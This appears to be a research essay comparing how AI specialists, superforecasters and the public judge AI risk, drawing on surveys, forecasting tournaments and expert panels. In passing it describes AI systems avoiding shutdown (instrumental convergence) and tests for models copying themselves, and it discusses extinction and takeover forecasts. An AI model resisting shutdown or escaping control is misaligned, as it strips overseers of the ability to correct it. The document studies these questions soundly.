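The experts were much less worried than the public about AI that takes over a task from a driver or a doctor, but they tended to see more risk in crime, automated news and discrimination. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a difference of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. The differences for cars and medical treatment are clearly larger than that. Those where experts saw more risk are only suggestive because they fall within that margin, though they fit Pew's finding that specialists worry as much as the public about bias and misinformation.

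Both groups rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than criminal misuse. They presumably allowed for how unlikely they thought it was, so these figures can't be read as judgments of how bad each outcome would be. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity. Their own table has it the other way round, with an overall value of −81 for experts and −43 for the public.)

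An average of −43 for the end of humanity is strange, and it suggests that some lay participants were not reading closely. They gave 75 ratings in a survey that took a median of just under ten minutes. But careless answers would pull the public's averages towards the middle of the scale, so they can't explain why the public's average risk rating was higher than the experts'.

Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Brauner and colleagues used each person's average ratings of risk and benefit to predict how good or bad they judged the scenarios overall. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and twice as much for the public. An expert and a lay person who see the same risks and benefits in AI could therefore still disagree about whether it is good.

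### Researchers' main worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, placing each in up to three.

Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI might cause catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

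The 3.4% looks small partly because of how the answers were categorized. Another 4.0% of answers were about aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% were about humans losing the power to make decisions. If no answer was counted twice, about 10% of researchers had a main worry related to advanced AI, roughly as many as named malicious use. But some answers in these four categories may have been about more ordinary problems.

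More importantly, people's main worry may not be the outcome they 
think most likely, or the one they think least likely, so it doesn't show what probability they give to extinction. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century and is certain that it is already spreading false news. She may well name false news as her main worry because she sees it every day. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% may name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. Only the colleague would be counted in the survey as worried about existential risk, although the first researcher thinks extinction is 50 times as likely. In another survey of AI researchers, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. That result is compatible with the 3.4% because the two surveys used different questions.

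The answers show which dangers come to mind first, and for most AI researchers extinction isn't one of them. This finding calls for some caution because the response rate was 7.6%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also borrowed questions from surveys of the UK public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the UK public had answered a year earlier. Still, it matches Pew's finding that specialists and the public differ more over AI's benefits than over its harms.

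A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, supports this more directly. It compared 2,352 AI scientists with the public and grouped people by the risks and benefits they perceived. The scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits (41% against 21%). In answering Pew's question, such people would have to say which feeling was stronger or that the two were equal, so their answers could make them look less worried than they are.

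The O'Donovan paper was published in March 2026, but its survey answers were almost two years old by then, as were Pew's. Experts or the public may have changed their minds since. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has newer answers from 272 experts, but no public sample to compare them with. The experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. These shares are much higher than those in the O'Donovan survey partly because each expert chose three risks from a short list, so they aren't evidence that concern has grown.

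### Familiarity with safety research

An expert in building AI may know little about the arguments that it could be dangerous. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). He asked 111 specialists, about two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

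One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, they would tend to avoid being switched off, because a system that is off can't achieve its goal. Of the specialists, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

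Specialists who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

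This correlation is the opposite of the one for chemicals, where people who understood dose better tended to see less risk. Learning about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, mostly from an AI safety fellowship programme, and they would contribute to the correlation in either case.

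Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that information changes minds. Participants' opinions moved only slightly after he gave them one of four short texts to read, three of which warned about advanced technology. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, since the course that changed people's views of GM food lasted five weeks.

The survey also shows how much question wording matters. Of the same specialists, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a risk is real but that others exaggerate it, and a headline based on only one of the questions would misrepresent that position. Field's response rate was about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

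### Men and women

Research on nuclear risk did not establish whether scientific training narrows the difference between men's and women's judgments of risk, because nobody had asked scientists and the public the same questions. Pew did ask AI specialists and the public the same questions about AI.

| Answer | Male specialists | Female specialists | Men in public | Women in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
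| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |

Women were less positive than men in both groups, and the gaps were larger among specialists, so expertise in AI does not seem to reduce them. It is less clear whether expertise increases them. On the first question, the gap was 27 percentage points among specialists and 10 among the public, but in each group men were almost twice as likely as women to be positive. So few men and women in the public were positive that the gap between them could not be very wide in percentage points.

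Some of the difference between men and women may come from the work they do. If women in the sample more often study AI's social effects and men more often build models, a comparison within each field would show a smaller gap. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of female researchers named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

Most specialists are men, but in Pew's figures this accounts for only a small part of the gap between specialists and the public. Female specialists were less than half as likely as women in the public to be more concerned than excited, and were also less likely to be so than men in the public. If half of the specialists had been women, about 17.5% would have been more concerned than excited, instead of 15%, compared with 51% of the public.

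These results are consistent with the gender part of the white male effect. They can't be used to test the part about race, because too few Black and Hispanic specialists replied for Pew to report their answers separately.

### Universities and companies

Pew found that 60% of AI specialists at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. This resembles the affiliation effect among toxicologists, but it measures trust, not perceived risk. An academic may think AI companies are careless but that their products are too limited to do much damage, while an engineer may trust her own company and still believe it is building something very dangerous.

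People in business were also judging companies that in many cases included their own employer. When Pew asked about the government's ability to regulate AI, the two groups differed by only 8 points (56% of those at universities and 48% of those in business lacked confidence). A general distrust of institutions among academics could therefore explain some of the 21-point gap over companies, but probably not most of it.

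Surveys that come closer to measuring perceived risk show a weaker pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which suggests some scepticism about what AI can do. But they were also slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Karanam, who did most of the survey's coding, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share who named existential risk was about the same in companies and universities.

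In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale. Only about 18 respondents were from industry, so a difference this small could be chance. Safety researchers averaged 1.57. There were only about ten of them, and most came from one programme, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. On this question, a specialist's area of work seems to matter much more than whether they work in industry or academia.

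### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That is slightly more people than in Pew's sample of specialists, but the signatories selected themselves, so the letter can't be used to estimate how common their views are among specialists.

A list of signatures doesn't show what share of the people who could have signed did so. If 10,000 people could have signed, 1,100 signatures would be 11% of them, and if 50,000 could have signed, it would be about 2%. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, but they may also have never seen it, thought it pointless or worried about their jobs. Unlike a survey, which lets people say they disagree, the list doesn't separate those who disagreed from those who didn't sign for other reasons.

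People can also sign the same text for different reasons. One employee may think a catastrophe is likely, while another thinks it very unlikely but wants more caution anyway. Their signatures therefore don't give researchers a risk rating to compare with the public's.

At least 1,100 people who work for AI companies were concerned enough to sign the letter, so some people in the industry are worried about what it is building. There could still be an affiliation effect, since that is a difference between averages. To find out whether AI company employees are less worried on average than academics or the public, researchers would have to draw a random sample of employees and ask all three groups the same questions.

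## Are AI specialists more worried than skilled forecasters?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely as superforecasters did. Specialists in nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens also gave higher estimates than superforecasters, so the gap was not limited to AI. In 2026, superforecasters thought a much smaller AI disaster was slightly more likely than experts did. The two results are compatible, because someone can expect a technology to cause serious accidents and still think it very unlikely to kill a large part of humanity.

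### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade each other. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, while others studied existential risk in general.

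Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

Paying forecasters for accuracy would have meant waiting until 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants instead earned bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and predicting what other participants would forecast. If the superforecasters' median for an event was 2%, someone who had predicted a median of 3% would do better than someone who had predicted 15%. This gives people a reason to learn what the other side thinks, but it doesn't reward anyone for being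 right when most participants are wrong.

The organisers defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table shows each group's median probability for these outcomes by 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and the figures for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

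| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists in the field | Superforecasters | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogen, catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen, extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
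| Natural pathogen, catastrophe | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen, extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |

Specialists and superforecasters differed most on AI in percentage points. But in relative terms, they were about as far apart on extinction from nuclear weapons as on extinction from AI, and much further apart on extinction from an engineered pathogen. The comparison is rough because the final figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens come from only 13 and 7 specialists, respectively. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so replacing one specialist could have changed it a lot.

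*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a separate study with more nuclear specialists, found the same pattern. In it, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Members of the US public gave 10%.

Superforecasters gave higher figures than biology specialists for some risks. They thought a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was slightly more likely, and they expected a slightly higher number of deadly laboratory leaks by 2050. The specialists' median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19. Oddly, the specialists gave the higher probability that an engineered pathogen would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100.

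Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster. The specialists may also have had in mind routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The different end dates may explain some of the inconsistency too.

People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Similarly, toxicologists who rated one hazard high tended to rate others high. At least part of the gap over AI may therefore come from a general view of how fragile civilisation is, rather than from specialists' knowledge of AI.

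### How the experts were recruited

The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier competitions and joined through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The institute found experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. As a result, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

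An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 58% of experts who had never been to a meetup held exactly the same range of views as the superforecasters, and the other 42% all gave higher estimates. The median expert would then be at this point among the experts who had not attended:

$$\frac{50}{58} \approx 0.86.$$

The median expert would then agree with a superforecaster who was more worried than 86% of the others. If the superforecasters' estimates were widely spread, recruitment alone could produce a large gap. The real effect was probably smaller, since not everyone at a meetup is worried about AI. Also, the 42% is for all the experts, and the share among AI specialists may have been different.

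Dropout may also have changed the groups. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Experts who thought the subject far-fetched had little reason to spend months debating it, so those who stayed may have been more worried than those who left.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, the average answer for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 16.2%, while the median was 5%. A few very high answers can produce a gap this large. For example, if ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 60%, their median is 5% and their average is 15.9%.

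The AI Impacts median is close to the 3% that AI specialists gave for extinction in the tournament, even though AI Impacts did not recruit from the existential-risk community. Recruitment is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the specialists' figure was high. But a permanent loss of power is a broader outcome than extinction. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted also didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

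### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute asked college graduates some of the same questions. Their median estimates of nuclear risk were 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for extinction, higher than those of both specialists and superforecasters.

Such figures depend heavily on the format of the question. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage, their median was 5%. When they gave it as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The second figure is smaller by a factor of

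$$0.05 \times 15{,}000{,}000 = 750{,}000.$$

The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole change. Either way, comparing how likely the public and specialists think extinction is would be close to meaningless, because someone who considers it "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% on a percentage scale and one in a million on the other.

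An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but the institute had not tested it. Specialists and superforecasters answered in the same format, so the difference between their estimates is more reliable than either estimate.

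### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, particularly about distant events, where they faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

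In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-run estimates would be. However, a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous once it is far more capable could also explain why their forecasts were extreme only for the long run.

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because superforecasters made up just over half of the tournament's participants and usually gave low figures. Anyone who gave low figures and assumed that others did the same would have predicted the group's forecasts well without knowing anything more about the future.

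### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 were "concerned" about AI and 11 were "skeptics". All the concerned participants were specialists, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

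Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. During the project, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% does not measure how far apart specialists and superforecasters are in general. The study is more useful as a test of why debate fails. Lack of effort is an unlikely reason, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Misunderstanding also seems unlikely, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

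Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the top cruxes would close the gap by about 5% on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. An average of 5% could arise, for example, if a finding had a 10% chance of occurring and would halve the gap, while its absence would leave the gap unchanged.

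The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

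Their estimates were closer over a longer period. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, so both the longer period and the broader outcome may have narrowed the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The concerned group began from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

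One calculation helps to explain the sceptics' caution about such arguments. If an argument has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, its conclusion has a probability of

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

But a weak argument for one route to catastrophe doesn't rule out other routes. A concerned participant might accept the 33% and add the chance of disasters the argument leaves out. A sceptic might give each step only a 30% chance, which would make the conclusion about 130 times less likely.

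### Who was right about the short run?

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

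On AI, however, the specialists did better. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
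| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent tests of judgment.

Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. Specialists may simply tend to expect rapid progress in the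 technologies they know, an expectation that was more accurate for AI than for hydrogen.

Most individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither mostly very worried nor mostly unworried, so their accuracy gives little reason to favor either view. The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore not much evidence for their estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on what powerful AI would do and how people would respond.

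### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The public sample is largely made up of especially engaged participants from earlier research, so they may think more carefully about AI than the average American does, even though the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

The table combines results from two rounds in 2026, both reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The harm event comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on answers from May and June. The other rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May.

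| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Year when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

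Superforecasters thought the harm event was more likely than experts did, but only by 8 points. Chance may explain some of this difference, since the panel had just 60 or so superforecasters in an earlier round. The gap between either group and the public is much wider, and is the reverse of the usual expert–lay gap.

The public's low figure fits its expectation that AI will progress more slowly. Someone who doubts that AI will be able to run a power grid has less reason to expect an AI error to cause a deadly blackout. He may still dislike the technology, as many people in the Pew surveys did. Superforecasters were the most likely to expect both a serious accident and a positive effect overall, which is consistent if they think AI will be widely used.

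The threshold for a harm event is also far lower than for a global catastrophe. One plane crash caused by AI could kill 50 people, while a global catastrophe today would kill more than 800 million. Forecasters mostly expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that, if a harm event happens by 2050, it will happen by 2035. For the median expert, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035.

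Experts estimated the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI in two scenarios. In one, progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% assuming slow progress. The institute's written summary gives the catastrophe medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still see much less risk of this kind.

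### Differences within the expert group

LEAP's expert panel includes people who are not AI specialists. The 277 experts in the round described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Computer scientists and industry staff made up 43% of the total, and some of the industry staff may not have built AI systems.

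A combined median can hide large differences between professions. Suppose most computer scientists and industry staff put the chance of some event at 20%, while most economists and policy researchers put it at 5%. Because the second group is larger, the overall median would be 5%, and readers would not learn that the people closest to the technology gave a probability four times as high. It is just as possible that economists and policy researchers are the more worried group, and readers can't tell from the combined figures which profession worries most.

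Individual experts disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions in the panel's early rounds, about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. The median expert's forecast of 62% for a harm event therefore doesn't show a consensus.

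### Why the figures don't form a trend

It is tempting to put the 12% from 2022 next to the 10% from 2026 and conclude that specialists have become slightly less worried. But the 12% was an overall estimate, while the 10% assumes rapid progress. An expert who gave the 2026 medians and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would have an overall estimate of

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 6\%.$$

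If she gave rapid progress only a 20% chance, the figure would be 3.6%. Many experts presumably expect something between the two scenarios, so neither figure is a good estimate of what the panel believes.

The panel has changed too. In 2022 the 12% came from AI specialists alone, many of whom may have joined because of an interest in existential risk. If AI specialists still averaged 12% and economists and policy researchers averaged 3%, a panel with the same mix of professions as LEAP's second round would average about 7%, a drop of 5 points without anyone changing their mind. The 2022 participants had also spent months debating the subject before they gave their final answers.

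Comparing the harm event with the tournament's questions would be even more misleading, because the outcomes differ greatly in severity. In the tournament, superforecasters gave far lower estimates than specialists for the death of a tenth of humanity. They gave higher estimates than specialists for the harm event, which was the death of 50 people.

A better way to measure change is to ask the same people the same question twice. LEAP did this with 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. These ratings don't measure how dangerous they expected AI to be.

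Superforecasters also seem to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, much sooner than they used to. At the end of the 2022 tournament, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. In 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2047 if it happens. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047. However, the definitions of AGI differ, and for the newer question forecasters had to predict what the panel will think. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier one, as noted in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

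In 2022, superforecasters said their estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 would rise from about 0.2% to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. That is closer to the specialists' 3% but still below it. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up thought powerful AI was 90% likely this century, but they still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

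## What can be inferred when specialists are the more worried group?

Experts usually see less risk in their own technology than other people do, so some commentators treat specialists' warnings about AI as especially strong evidence. This reasoning is sound if the specialists who raise the alarm would rarely do so over a safe technology, but it is much weaker if they entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous.

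### The argument and its critics

The investor Paul Graham wrote that AI risk is special because "people who understand AI well are more worried than people who understand it poorly". A request for data in an online thread about his claim, *Is this true?*, turned up little. One commenter compared AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction with a US survey in which 12% of people expected AI to be "extremely bad", and saw no great divergence. But the comparison means little because the first figure is a probability and the second is a share of people.

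*Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar argument. It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The page lists a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers, and concludes that "nothing about the situation looks like a business-as-usual corporate hype cycle".

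The argument reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

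The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, called this kind of rhetoric "brazen, anti-humanist, and, quite frankly, deranged". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accepts that AI executives behave differently from executives in earlier industries. Tobacco companies asked for more research and the nuclear industry played down accidents, whereas the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". He thinks the AI industry issues these warnings because they are useful to it.

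Graham and Kayser-Bril therefore agree that the warnings are unusual. The crux is how likely such warnings would be if AI were safe.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim, based on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. Its engineers would raise the alarm 30% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were not. If they do raise the alarm, the chance of danger becomes

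$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 40\%.$$

Now suppose the alarm comes from people who joined the field because it worried them. They would raise it 90% of the time if the technology were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, so the result is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.60} \approx 14\%.$$

The table adds a third invented group and shows what to conclude if each group stays silent.

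| Group | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if safe | Chance of danger after alarm | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| People who joined out of concern | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Erratic group | 6% | 5% | 12% | 10% |

The erratic group almost never warns about a technology, so its warnings are the most surprising. But they are nearly worthless as evidence, because the group warns about safe technologies almost as often as about dangerous ones. A warning is good evidence of danger only if it is unlikely when the technology is safe and much more likely when it is dangerous.

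Silence from the concerned group is stronger evidence of safety than silence from the engineers. Similarly, Paul Berg's later view that recombinant DNA was safe is more persuasive because he had helped to call for the pause.

Many alarms can add up to strong evidence, but only if people reach their conclusions separately. Each alarm from a member of the concerned group would multiply the odds of danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten independent alarms would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 86%. If all ten people got their worry from the same book, the last nine alarms would add very little. For this reason, a participant in the *Is this true?* thread asked for machine-learning researchers who had come to fear AI without reading LessWrong, a forum that has discussed the danger for years.

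A single resignation is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose an industry has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm even if the technology is safe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{5{,}000} \approx 99\%.$$

The public would then hear from an alarmed insider almost regardless of how large the danger was. The share of insiders who are alarmed would be much more informative, as would any new facts the person who resigned could report.

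### Which numbers fit AI specialists?

Nobody knows the real equivalents of the 30% and the 5%. To estimate them, researchers would need a list of technologies that included many harmless ones, and a record of how often the developers of each had raised the alarm. The historical cases of specialist alarm can't supply this, because they were recorded only when specialists were worried. Recombinant DNA is the one case among them in which the developers led the warnings, and the harm they feared never occurred.

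More basically, Graham's comparison with less knowledgeable people may be false. Pew Research Center found AI specialists far more positive than the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared US voters' and AI experts' judgments of 18 scenarios and found a difference in the same direction on catastrophe. Both groups thought existential outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical problems, but voters thought the existential outcomes more likely than experts did.

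The argument can still hold, because under Bayes' rule specialists' worry is evidence of danger if they are more worried than specialists in a safe technology would be, even if the public is more worried still. In one survey, roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. If hardly any nuclear engineers in the 1970s would have said the same of nuclear power, the contrast would be striking even if the public feared both technologies more than the specialists did. The classic nuclear studies mostly collected ratings, not probabilities, so they contain no comparable figure.

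*The Extinction Tournament* points out that specialists in most fields were more pessimistic than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which makes the AI specialists look less unusual. However, the people who answered about nuclear war and pathogens study those dangers and mostly don't build bombs or viruses. The tournament suggests that alarm is normal among risk specialists, but it doesn't show how unusual alarm is among people who build the technology.

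### Risk specialists and technology specialists

AI safety researchers are the closest real equivalent of the group that joined out of concern. In Field's survey, they agreed less than academics that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (averaging 1.86 against 3.18 on a five-point scale) and agreed more that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40). The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the direction of these differences matters more than the exact figures.

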